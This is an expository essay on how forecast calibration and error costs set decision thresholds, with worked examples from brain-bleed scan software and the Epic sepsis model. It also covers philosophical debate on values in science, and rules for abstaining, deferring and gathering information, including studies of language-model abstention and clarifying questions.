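Calibration can also fail when conditions change, so a hospital that buys a calibrated program still has to check it on its own patients. When Guo and colleagues adjust a network's forecasts, they assume that future cases will resemble the ones used for the adjustment. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) accordingly describes ordinary temperature scaling as a method for a single domain. Suppose the Würzburg software moved to a clinic where only 2% of scans show a bleed, and its error rates stayed the same. About 33% of its flagged scans would then show a bleed, so a forecast of 74% would be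 far too high.

Even that check is impossible for very rare events. If a program estimates the chance of some accident at 1 in 100,000 per use, 10,000 uses will probably pass without one. But the same would happen 82% of the time if the true chance were twice as high, and 37% of the time if it were ten times as high. An accident-free record of that length is therefore weak evidence about which figure is right, so trust in probabilities of rare catastrophes has to be based on something other than counting accidents.

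### The cost of a calibration error

Suppose a program reports a 30% chance of a bleed for a group of scans in which 20% show one. Both numbers are above the 5% alarm threshold implied by the relative harms of missed bleeds and false alarms, so the program raises the alarm either way and the error does no harm.

Now suppose it reports 3% for a group in which 8% show a bleed. The program waits, and its expected cost is 0.08 × 19 = 1.52 per scan. With the correct forecast, it would have raised the alarm, at an expected cost of 0.92. This error is half the size of the other one, but it raises the expected cost by 0.60 per scan.

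Hu and Wu turned this kind of difference into a measure in *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024). For a given set of utilities, the difference is how much more a person would gain on average by acting on the true frequency behind each forecast than on the forecast itself. *Calibration decision loss* is the largest such difference over all sets of utilities between 0 and 1. The utilities are limited to this range because multiplying them by ten would also multiply the loss by ten. If this loss is small, anyone can act on the forecasts without losing much, whatever they care about.

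Gopalan and Hu show that this loss is always between the square of the ECE and twice the ECE. Two forecasters with the same ECE of 0.05 can cause very different losses. One always says 50% when the true chance is 55%. A person who earns 1 for guessing the outcome correctly and 0 otherwise might guess wrong 55% of the time instead of 45%, a loss of 0.10. The other forecaster's predictions are spread evenly between 5% and 100%, each 5 percentage points too high. No user of these predictions loses more than 0.003, because few of them fall on the wrong side of any one decision threshold, and those that do are close to it, where a wrong action loses little.

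In general, nobody can estimate calibration decision loss from data. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts all differ slightly and lie between 1/3 and 2/3. As with narrow bins, there is too little data for each forecast. Each one occurs only once in any sample, so the frequency of the outcome appears to be 0% or 100%. The measured loss is therefore at least 1/9 however large the sample is, although the true loss is zero.

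The distance to the nearest perfectly calibrated forecaster is a measure that ignores tiny differences between forecasts. It can be estimated, but *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can be small even when forecasts lead to disastrous decisions. In a version of the paper's example for the scan reader, 5% of scans show a bleed, and the program reports 4.9% for every scan with a bleed and 5.1% for every scan without one. Each forecast is within 0.1 percentage points of the calibrated answer of 5%, but the program gets every decision wrong. Its average loss is 1.90, twice the loss from always raising the alarm.

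Researchers therefore have to give something up, and Rossellini and colleagues limit the alternatives that a person might regret not using. They allow only policies in which a higher forecast never leads to less precaution, since nobody would carry an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. Their *cutoff calibration error* is the largest total gap between forecasts and outcomes within any range of forecasts, divided by the total number of cases. For Program B, the worst range contains the five scans at 80%. Those forecasts add up to 4 bleeds but there are only 3, so the error is 1/10. If costs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, no permitted policy can improve on trusting the forecasts by more than twice this error.

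Bairaktari and colleagues' objection that this restriction overlooks systematic overconfidence seems too strong. The restriction permits changing Program B's 10% and 80% to 20% and 60%, because they stay in the same order. It does exclude corrections that reverse the order, which would matter if bleeds were more common at a predicted 30% than at a predicted 40%.

Their own solution allows every alternative policy but requires the person to do something like round the forecasts before acting. Rounding groups many cases under each number, so their true frequency can be measured. With ordinary bins, the error of such an estimate shrinks only with the cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes eight times as many cases. They prove that their measure, which uses soft-edged bins, does nearly as well as any measure could. I expect most users would accept the rounding, because few decisions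 depend on the difference between 7.1% and 7.2%.

### Calibration to stated utilities

Protecting every possible user is much harder when there are more than two states. A program that distinguishes ten findings produces ten probabilities for each scan, and two scans will almost never have the same ten. Hegazy and colleagues note that the data needed to check full calibration grow exponentially with the number of classes.

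Their alternative, *utility calibration*, begins with utilities that the user has stated. For each case, the forecast implies an action and an expected utility *v* for that action. An auditor compares *v* with the utility *u* that the user actually receives, and looks for the range of expected utilities with the largest total discrepancy:

utility calibration error = max over ranges I of |E[(u − v) · 1{v in I}]|,

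where 1{v in I} is 1 if *v* falls in the range and 0 otherwise. However many classes there are, the auditor has to track only one number per case.

In the running example, a forecast of 3% implies an expected cost of 0.57 from waiting. If the true frequency is 8%, the actual cost is 1.52, a discrepancy of 0.95. A forecast of 30% implies an expected cost of 0.70 from raising the alarm. If the true frequency is 20%, the actual cost is 0.80. Under utility calibration, that discrepancy of 0.10 is an error even though raising the alarm was the right action.

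Utility calibration makes predictions of a decision's utility reliable, but it mostly gives up the guarantee that no other decision would have been better. Hegazy and colleagues say that they aim for reliable estimates of utility, not for the best decisions. Suppose a program judges the overall chance of a bleed correctly but confuses a minor type of bleed with one that needs immediate surgery. If raising an ordinary alarm has the same utility for both types, the program can predict that utility perfectly and still miss that calling a surgeon would have been better for the second type.

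The audit is also less general. If the hospital now assigns a missed bleed a loss of 5 instead of 19, the old audit no longer applies. An auditor can test several sets of utilities and report the worst result, but for a rich enough class of utilities nobody can estimate the worst case in advance, so the auditor can only check particular utilities as users raise them.

A model can also pass an audit because its errors cancel out. Futami, Huang and Takeuchi (2026), in *Hierarchical Utility Calibration for Structured Multiclass Decisions*, study forecasts that move from broad categories to narrow ones, such as from a group of diseases to a level of severity. A model might overestimate utility by 0.1 at one step and underestimate it by 0.1 at the next, and pass the audit with an error of zero. A doctor who later used only the first step would then be relying on the 0.1 overestimate. Their method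 audits each step separately, with the same utilities, so engineers can also see which part of the model to correct.

*Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to controllers, which use forecasts to choose a plan. It weights each forecast error by how much that error changes the utility of the chosen plan. In one example, a controller tries to keep a system near a target despite random disturbances, and the penalty grows with the square of the distance from the target. The forecast then has to be right only about the average disturbance and the average squared disturbance. Other errors in the predicted distribution make no difference, but they could matter under a different penalty.

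## How the costs of error set a decision threshold

Someone who trusts a calibrated forecast still has to decide how high the probability must be before acting. With two possible actions, there is a single cutoff, the *decision threshold*, which depends only on how bad each kind of error is.

### The formula

Let *p* be the probability of a bleed, C_FA the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a missed bleed. Raising the alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p) · C_FA, and waiting has an expected cost of p · C_M. The alarm is the better action when p · C_M is larger than (1 − p) · C_FA, which rearranges to

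p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_M).

In the running example, this gives 1 / (1 + 19), the 5% threshold used so far.

Correct decisions can have costs too, since a patient may die of a cancer that doctors caught early. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) therefore replaces C_M with the *benefit* of a correct alarm, which is the cost of a miss minus the cost of a detected case. Its example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The paper puts the risk of death or severe illness at 95% for a missed cancer, 15% for a detected one and 5% for needless surgery on a benign tumour. The benefit of detection is 95 − 15 = 80, so the threshold is 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%.

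People who can't put a number on how bad a missed cancer is can often say how many needless operations they would accept to find one cancer. An answer of 16 gives a threshold of 1 / (1 + 16), again about 6%. That ratio applies to patients whose risk is right at the threshold. Most women above the threshold have a much higher risk, and in the ADNEX data there would be only about 0.6 needless operations for each cancer found.

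Hospitals with different costs can therefore use the same program but act differently on the same calibrated forecast. One that considers a missed bleed only four times as bad as a false alarm has a threshold of 20%, so it should wait when the forecast is 10%. A hospital might even change its threshold between shifts without changing the program. If one radiologist covers the night shift and each false alarm delays other urgent scans, the cost of a false alarm might rise from 1 to 4, which raises the threshold to 4 / 23, or 17%.

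Real thresholds vary for similar reasons, and experts disagree about them. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) found recommended risk thresholds of 1.66%, 2% and 3% for prescribing women the drug tamoxifen to prevent breast cancer. Wynants and colleagues also note that doctors and patients tend to value outcomes differently, and these researchers think the patients' views ultimately matter more.

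### Thresholds that assume the wrong costs

Many programs act when a probability passes 50%. The formula gives this threshold only if both errors are equally bad. At a 40% chance of a bleed, a scan reader with this default would wait, even though the expected cost is 7.6 for waiting and 0.6 for raising an alarm.

Choosing the cut-off that gives the highest accuracy also assumes that all errors are equally bad, because accuracy counts each error once. Accuracy is still the usual measure of success. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine learning conferences, and found that more than half of the papers on yes-or-no classifiers at two of the conferences reported accuracy.

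The ADNEX data show how much this can matter. The table shows the errors expected among 1,000 women, 410 of whom have cancer, at the error rates that Wynants and colleagues report. The last column uses their harm estimates to calculate how many women would die or become severely ill because of an error.

| Threshold | Missed cancers | False alarms | All errors | Women severely harmed by errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
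| 6% | 8 | 230 | 238 | 18 |
| 10% | 12 | 177 | 189 | 19 |
| 31% | 49 | 89 | 138 | 44 |
| 50% | 98 | 59 | 157 | 82 |

A threshold of 31% gives the fewest errors, but more than twice as many women come to harm as at 6%. The difference between 6% and 10% is tiny because patients whose risk falls between two nearby thresholds are close calls, so it matters little whether they are treated. A hospital therefore only needs to know roughly how many times worse one kind of error is than the other.

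The most accurate cut-off also depends on which patients happened to be in the sample. Wynants and colleagues warn that another sample from the same population could give a different cut-off, especially if the samples are small.

An alarm threshold of 90% guards only against false alarms, and would be right only if a false alarm were nine times as bad as a missed bleed. For the scan reader, the cautious rule is to leave a scan in the queue only with at least 95% confidence that there is no bleed, which is the same as a 5% alarm threshold. High thresholds make sense where acting wrongly is worse than wrongly failing to act, as when a court convicts someone, a face recognition system declares a match, or a language model answers a question it could have declined.

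### Net benefit and decision curves

Once somebody has chosen a threshold *t*, it can also serve to measure how useful a program is. *Net benefit* counts the cases found and subtracts the false alarms, after converting them into the same unit:

net benefit = (true alarms − false alarms × t / (1 − t)) / number of cases.

The fraction t / (1 − t) is the weight of one false alarm relative to one detected bleed. At a threshold of 5% it is 1/19, so 19 false alarms cancel out one detected bleed.

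The Würzburg software raised 294 true alarms and 101 false ones on 2,960 scans. This table compares it with raising the alarm for every scan and for none, in net bleeds found per 1,000 scans:

| Threshold | Software | Alarm for every scan | No alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99 | 102 | 0 |
| 5% | 98 | 59 | 0 |
| 20% | 91 | −117 | 0 |
| 80% | −37 | −3,470 | 0 |

At a 5% threshold, the software's advantage over raising an alarm for every scan equals the benefit of finding about 39 more bleeds per 1,000 scans with no extra false alarms.

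A *decision curve* plots these numbers for a range of thresholds, so that readers who disagree about costs can each look up the result for their own threshold. The software's alarms are the best of the three options for every threshold between 0.8% and 74%. The probability of a bleed is 0.8% after an unflagged scan and 74% after a flagged one, so someone with a threshold below 0.8% would want an alarm even for unflagged scans, and someone with a threshold above 74% would ignore even flagged ones. The table keeps the software's alarms fixed, whereas a full decision curve applies each threshold to the software's probabilities.

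Wynants and colleagues recommend showing results only for reasonable thresholds. For ovarian surgery, a very risk-averse person might choose a threshold as low as 1%. Few people would choose one above 50%, because that would mean considering needless surgery worse than an undetected cancer.

### Proper scores average over thresholds

A score is *proper* if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. The Brier score and the logarithmic penalty used in training are both proper. Both measure the gap between a probability and an outcome. Each is also equivalent to an average of the losses that many different users would incur by acting on the forecasts, even though its formula doesn't include a decision.

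If we scale the costs to add up to 1, so that a false alarm costs *c* and a miss costs 1 − *c*, the threshold equals *c*. Suppose many users, with thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1, all look at a scan with a 10% forecast.

- If there is a bleed, everyone with a threshold above 10% waits and pays 1 − c. Averaged over the whole crowd, the cost is 0.9² / 2 = 0.405.
- If there is no bleed, everyone with a threshold below 10% raises the alarm and pays *c*. The average cost is 0.1² / 2 = 0.005.

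The Brier scores for these two outcomes are 0.81 and 0.01, twice the average costs. The logarithmic penalty also sums costs over the crowd, but it weights each threshold c by 1 / (c(1 − c)), so users with very low or very high thresholds count for more. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) credits the statistician Mark Schervish with showing that every proper score is a weighted total of this kind.

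Proper scores therefore suit a developer who doesn't know what the users' costs will be. A common objection is that half of the Brier score's weight goes to thresholds above 50%, which imply that a false alarm is worse than a missed bleed. No hospital thinks that, so a program could earn a better Brier score by improving in a range that nobody uses. But measuring the cost at a single threshold ignores most of the information in a forecast. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) points out that such a score can't distinguish between two forecasts on the same side of the threshold, such as 6% and 90% for the scan reader.

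Flores and colleagues propose averaging cost only over a plausible range of thresholds. They tested this on breast cancer forecasts, using the range of 1.66% to 3% from the tamoxifen guidelines. One of their models, tuned for decisions at 2%, had a much worse Brier score than an ordinary version of the same model (0.042 against 0.026). But its average cost over the guideline range was about 20% lower, so choosing by Brier score would have meant picking the wrong model for this decision.

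AUROC measures how well a model ranks cases. Flores and colleagues describe a 2009 result by the statistician David Hand, who showed that for a calibrated model AUROC is also an average cost over thresholds, with each threshold weighted according to the model's own forecasts. AUROC can therefore score two models on the same patients under different assumptions about how bad a missed cancer is.

### The Epic sepsis model

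Sepsis is an extreme reaction by the body to an infection, and it damages the organs. About a third of patients who die in US hospitals have it. Early treatment saves lives, but the early signs are easy to miss. Epic Systems, whose software holds the medical records of more than half of US hospitals, released a model in 2018 that gives each patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

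Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. Aquino describes one that used 6 in the emergency department and 8 on inpatient wards. If the score were a calibrated probability in percent, an alert at 6 would mean the hospital considers a missed case about 16 times as bad as a needless check.

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which (7%) involved sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports that the model had an AUROC of 0.63 and was poorly calibrated. At a cut-off of 6, it raised alerts for 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%).

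These counts imply that 843 alerts were right and 6,128 were wrong, so about 12% of the patients with alerts had sepsis. That rate can be acceptable, since it is well above a threshold of 6%. But 5.4% of the patients without alerts also had sepsis. By the same reasoning as for the Würzburg software, the alerts are better than checking everybody or nobody only for thresholds between 5.4% and 12%. For the alerts to be useful, a hospital would have to consider a missed case between about 7 and 17 times as bad as a needless check. The Würzburg software is useful over a far wider range of thresholds because it separates the two groups of patients much better.

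Even this comparison overstates the model's benefit, because doctors were already treating many of the patients it flagged. Only 183 of the patients with correct alerts had not received antibiotics in time. If only those 183 could have benefited, there were 33 false alerts for each of them, and the net benefit over existing care at a 6% threshold is about −5 per 1,000 stays. This calculation is rough, because an alert may help in other ways and staff may ignore it.

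Repeated alerts increase the burden on staff. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model* reports that staff who responded every time a score passed 6 would have to evaluate patients 109 times to find one who developed sepsis within the next four hours.

Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low cut-off. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes a company statement that this setting would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, but that doctors and nurses on the wards would need a higher one. The company also said the model would probably have helped the 183 patients. Epic was right that the cut-off should depend on who receives the alert and what they do with it. But a higher cut-off would have missed more than the 67% of cases that the low one missed,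 and the AUROC doesn't depend on the cut-off. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later combined three studies of the model and found an average AUROC of 0.65.

Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, researcher Karandeep Singh attributes the gap between Epic's result and the Michigan team's mainly to different definitions of sepsis. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician first acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and ignored scores generated after a clinician had intervened. A model can do well under Epic's definition by picking up signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis, but an alert at that point has little value.

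Some evidence favours the model. In AJMC's *Using AI to Improve Sepsis-Related Outcomes*, a team that adopted the system reports randomly assigning about 600 emergency patients to standard care or to standard care plus alerts, which also went to pharmacists. Patients in the alert group got antibiotics sooner, and after five months the team decided it would be unethical to withhold the alerts from anyone. The team was assessing its own project, and the trial can't separate the effect of the score from the effect of involving pharmacists. Still, the result is compatible with Michigan's. If a pharmacist can check an alert quickly, a false alarm wastes less time, and a weak predictor may be worth using.

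Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in August 2022. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports that the company switched to an international consensus definition of sepsis. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* adds that the company reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders and began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own data before use.

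The new version is better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 patient visits in four US health systems. The new version's AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With cut-offs that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. As of August 2025, though, more than 100 organisations were still using the old version.

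The cut-off needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied Emory's cut-off could miss far more cases than it expected. The 60% target also implies a judgment about the costs of error. If the scores were calibrated probabilities, these cut-offs would imply that a missed case is about six times as bad as a false alert at Michigan but less than twice as bad at Emory, and there is no obvious reason for the costs to differ so much.

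False alerts also remain common. Wong and colleagues found that staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that develops within 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, another study of the new version, found an AUROC of 0.86 when it counted each hospital stay once, but only 0.62 when it counted every prediction. By the second measure, there were about 24 false alerts for each true one. Both AUROCs are valid, but the second reflects the experience of a nurse who responds to each alert.

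### Rudner, Jeffrey and the scientist's job

Epic's defence was that it supplies a score and hospitals decide when to act on it. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether experts can divide the work in this way. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the classic argument that they can't:

1. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses as part of their job.
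2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. To accept one, a scientist must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists make value judgements as part of their job.

Rudner's argument is harder to dismiss than earlier ones because it concerns a step that even an ideal scientist must take. Other philosophers had pointed out that values influence which topics scientists study, and that scientists have personal biases. Their opponents could reply that choosing a topic comes before the science, and that bias is a failure to do science properly.

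Steps 3 and 4 amount to the threshold formula. Rudner compares the hypothesis that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Suppose that wrongly accepting the drug is 999 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, while for the buckles the ratio is 4. The formula then demands 99.9% confidence for the drug and 80% for the buckles. (The ratios are invented.)

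Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejects the first premise. He thinks scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, because how serious a mistake would be depends on what people do with the hypothesis, which the hypothesis doesn't specify. Suppose the hypothesis is that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. The evidence might be strong enough to justify vaccinating pet monkeys but too weak to justify vaccinating children, so there is no right answer to whether a scientist should accept the hypothesis. The problem is worse for a law of nature, which may bear on countless decisions with different stakes.

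Jeffrey also denies that people have to accept a hypothesis before they can act on it. If someone thinks the ice on a lake has an 80% chance of holding, and would enjoy an afternoon's skating as much as they would dislike a soaking, they may reasonably decide to skate without treating the ice as certainly safe.

Rudner had anticipated the suggestion that scientists should report only probabilities. He replied that a scientist who determines that the probability is *p* has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is *p*. This hypothesis could also be wrong, so the scientist must again decide whether the evidence for it is strong enough.

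This reply seems to skip a logical step. Having a 10% degree of belief in a bleed is different from accepting the claim that 10% is the correct figure. Someone who finds 5% and 15% equally plausible can average them to 10% and choose between sounding the alarm and waiting without accepting either figure. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly by distinguishing private from public decisions. This approach is more promising because, while a private degree of belief may require no decision, an adviser who publishes a number has to decide when to stop checking it, and other people bear the consequences if it is wrong.

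### Values inside the data

In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas applies the argument to earlier stages of research, when scientists choose methods, classify what they observe and interpret the results. An error in any of these choices can have foreseeable costs. Her main example is a 1978 study in which researchers fed rats three different doses of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years and then examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next 14 years, three other groups re-examined the slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had liver cancer.

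Classifying too many of the unclear slides as healthy makes dioxin look safer than it is and leads to weak regulation, while classifying too many as cancerous leads to needless regulation. The US state of Maine did weaken its water standards after an industry-sponsored re-examination. Douglas concludes that a scientist who classifies such slides should consider which error would be worse.

Douglas argues that scientists often can't report how uncertain each classification is and carry that uncertainty through to the final result, in reply to the objection, in Jeffrey's spirit, that they could do so. For instance, studies of disease often take the cause of death from death certificates, which are unreliable for some rare cancers, and nobody knows exactly how unreliable. She also repeats Rudner's point that an estimate of uncertainty can itself be wrong. Her first, practical point is stronger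 because it doesn't depend on treating every probability as something a scientist accepts.

Another objection is that scientists should pursue the truth and leave the consequences to others. Douglas replies that society expects everyone else to consider the foreseeable results of their mistakes, and punishes reckless driving, for example. Society could exempt scientists if knowledge mattered more than anything else, but limits on experiments with human subjects show that people don't believe it does.

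If whoever classifies the slides leans towards "cancer" to protect the public, and the regulator then sets a low threshold for the same reason, they count the same concern twice. The regulator also can't correct for this without knowing about it. A program that supplies probabilities to many users should therefore record doubtful cases as doubtful wherever possible. Where somebody has to draw a line, they should say where they drew it.

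Machine learning involves many such choices. Someone must decide how to label the ambiguous scans used to train the scan reader. Höltgen argues that every probability depends on modelling choices, and notes that even a rain forecast requires deciding how little rain counts as no rain. Evaluating models carries similar risks. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) considers a contest to predict people's life outcomes, in which the models did poorly. Governments may pass up useful tools if researchers wrongly conclude that such outcomes are hard to predict, or waste money and harm the people they meant to help if researchers wrongly conclude the opposite.

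### Who should set the threshold

On Jeffrey's view, a developer should supply calibrated probabilities and leave the threshold to whoever bears the costs of error. Wynants and colleagues reach the same conclusion for medicine on practical grounds. They argue that the threshold isn't part of the model, and that patients can set their own when there is time to talk. In an emergency, patients can't be asked, so the hospital has to choose a threshold in advance.

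Rudner's and Douglas's arguments imply that the developer's work involves value judgements even when the hospital chooses the threshold, but not that the developer should choose it instead. The Epic case supports this. Hospitals could choose any threshold, but Epic had chosen what counted as sepsis and when it began, and no threshold could correct for a model that had learned to recognise cases doctors were already treating.

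The two positions are compatible in practice. The cut-off is a single number that hospitals can change, so the developer has little reason to fix it. Definitions and labels are much harder to change after training, so the developer should settle them with the people the system will affect. Rudner thought that objectivity requires scientists to be precise about their value judgements. For an alert system, a hospital could do this by writing down the ratio behind its cut-off, such as treating one missed case as equal in harm to 16 needless checks, so that doctors and patients can dispute it.

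## Abstaining, deferring and gathering more information

One threshold is enough when a system can only raise the alarm or wait. Most systems can also decline to answer, pass the case to a person or get more information first. The system should choose one of these actions when that action has a lower expected loss than acting now.

### Chow's rule

Simeone describes two ways to score an abstention. Evaluators judging the system alone can give each abstention a fixed penalty, while those judging the whole process can use the result of the decision that the person or backup system then makes.

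For a fixed penalty, Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), a paper on pattern recognition, derives the best rule. Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and abstaining costs *c*. An answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected cost of 1 − p, so the system should answer only if

p > 1 − c.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses *c* = 0.2 as an example. On a yes-or-no question, the system answers "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 80%, answers "no" if it is below 20%, and otherwise abstains. The probability doesn't have to be exact, since 88% and 96% both lead to "yes". If *c* is 0.5 or more, the system should never abstain on such a question, because the likelier answer is right at least half the time.

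The penalty for abstaining can also differ between cases, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). For example, a referral may carry a higher penalty at 3 a.m. than at noon. If the two kinds of error have different penalties, the system should compare the penalty for abstaining with the expected penalty of its best answer.

Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that errors in the probabilities make the rule suboptimal, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For example, a model that reads scans and is overconfident only when it reports "no bleed" could have a stricter threshold for that answer alone.

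### Answer rate and error rate

*Selective prediction* means answering only when confidence is high enough. A stricter cut-off lowers both the answer rate and the number of errors, but with diminishing returns. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains Chow's result that the slope of this trade-off equals the rejection threshold, which is the highest chance of error the system accepts. With calibrated confidence on yes-or-no questions, the first answers withheld have about a 50% chance of being wrong, so withholding two removes one error on average. Once the cut-off reaches 90%, withholding ten more answers removes about one error and nine correct answers.

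Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, had language models list the facts they needed for a question, rate their confidence in each, and answer only if the average was at least 90%. The table compares this method with ordinary step-by-step prompting on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test built around common misconceptions, and on a set of short factual questions.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
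|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, always answering | 86.9% | 13.1% | 0% |
| TruthfulQA, with abstention | 78.7% | 8.9% | 12.3% |
| Short questions, always answering | 58.8% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Short questions, with abstention | 55.6% | 27.4% | 17.0% |

Şenol found that 69% of the answers the models withheld on TruthfulQA would have been right, so they lost about two right answers for every wrong one they avoided. Abstaining there was worthwhile only if a wrong answer was more than about three times as bad as an abstention. On the short questions, which were much harder for the models, they avoided about four wrong answers for every right one they lost. These figures need some caution because the small Mistral 7B and the far more capable GPT-5.5 got almost identical TruthfulQA scores without abstention (89.1% and 89.0%), which suggests that something about the test hid real differences between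 models.

Some developers would rather promise a maximum error rate than put a price on abstaining. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, propose a way to do this:

1. Collect questions with known answers, and record the model's uncertainty and whether it was right.
2. For each candidate cut-off, count the errors among the answers that pass it.
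3. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate, to allow for luck.
4. Choose the cut-off that lets through the most answers while keeping this bound below the target.

Suppose 200 answers pass a cut-off and 10 are wrong. The observed error rate is 5%, but at 95% confidence the simpler of the paper's two upper bounds on the true error rate is 13.7%, and the more exact bound is about 8%. With 2,000 answers and the same observed error rate, the simpler bound falls to 7.7%. Trying many cut-offs requires a stricter bound for each. If no cut-off meets the target, the method reports that the target is unattainable.

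The guarantee holds only if future questions resemble the test questions, and it covers only the average error rate. A set of answers with a 5% error rate can include some with a 40% chance of being wrong. Chow's rule would withhold those whenever the penalty for abstaining is less than 0.4 times the penalty for a wrong answer.

### When a second test is worth its cost

The *value of information* is how much the expected loss of the system's best action would fall if it could see the new information before acting. The information is worth getting if this reduction is larger than the loss incurred in getting it.

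Suppose a second test for a brain bleed costs 0.2 and always reveals the truth. The hospital would make no errors after the test, so the test's value is the expected cost of acting without it. If *p* is the probability of a bleed, that cost is the smaller of 19*p* for waiting and 1 − *p* for raising the alarm. The test is worth ordering if both are above 0.2, so *p* must be between 0.2 / 19, or about 1%, and 80%. Outside this range the program should skip the test and wait if *p* is lower or raise the alarm if *p* is higher. The test is most valuable at 5%, the old alarm threshold, where it saves 0.95 before subtracting the cost of the test.

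Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) introduced these two limits to medicine as the "testing" threshold and the "test-treatment" threshold. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, give formulas for imperfect tests. Let *Se* be the share of bleeds that the test detects, *Sp* the share of healthy patients it clears, and *k* its price. At the running example's costs, the limits are

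lower = (1 − Sp + k) / (1 − Sp + 19 · Se)

upper = (Sp − k) / (Sp + 19 · (1 − Se)).

Suppose a test detects 95% of bleeds, clears 90% of healthy patients and again has a cost of 0.2. It is worth ordering when the probability of a bleed is between 1.7% and 38%. The next table shows expected costs, including the cost of the test.

| Chance of a bleed | Act now | Perfect test | Imperfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
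| 1% | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| 3% | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The upper limit falls so far because missing a bleed is so harmful. If the chance of a bleed is 50% and the imperfect test finds nothing, the chance is still 5.3%, just above the alarm threshold. The hospital would raise the alarm whatever the result, so the test would be useless.

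Real tests often give a range of results, and the hospital chooses where "positive" begins. Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that treating a test's error rates as fixed makes doctors order too few tests. For example, if a patient has a 50% chance of a bleed, the hospital could count only the images with the least sign of bleeding as negative, and a negative result might then bring the chance below 5%.

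### Asking the user

For a language-model agent, the extra information is often something only the user knows. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a model list what the user might want, give each possibility a probability, and simulate the likely replies to a question. The agent asked the question only if the expected improvement in its final action outweighed the burden on the user.

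They compared this with several other methods, including one that asked questions until the model's stated confidence passed a fixed cut-off. Across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and shopping, their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One task mixed animal guessing, where a correct guess was worth 1, with diagnosis, where it was worth 10. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, the method scored 14.14, against 11.49 for the best confidence cut-off. A single cut-off requires the same confidence for an animal as for a disease, which probably explains much of the difference.

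Without such a calculation, agents seem poor at judging which questions matter. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 43 planning tasks in which an operator held facts missing from the records. In one task, planning rides for two vehicles, the best plan changed when the agent learned that vehicle 1 had to return by 10:00, but not when it learned that vehicle 2 had to return by 10:40. Across all tasks, the agents uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of similar facts that didn't. Their first plans were impossible to carry out on 58–98% of tasks, compared with 5–28% when they had every fact at the start.

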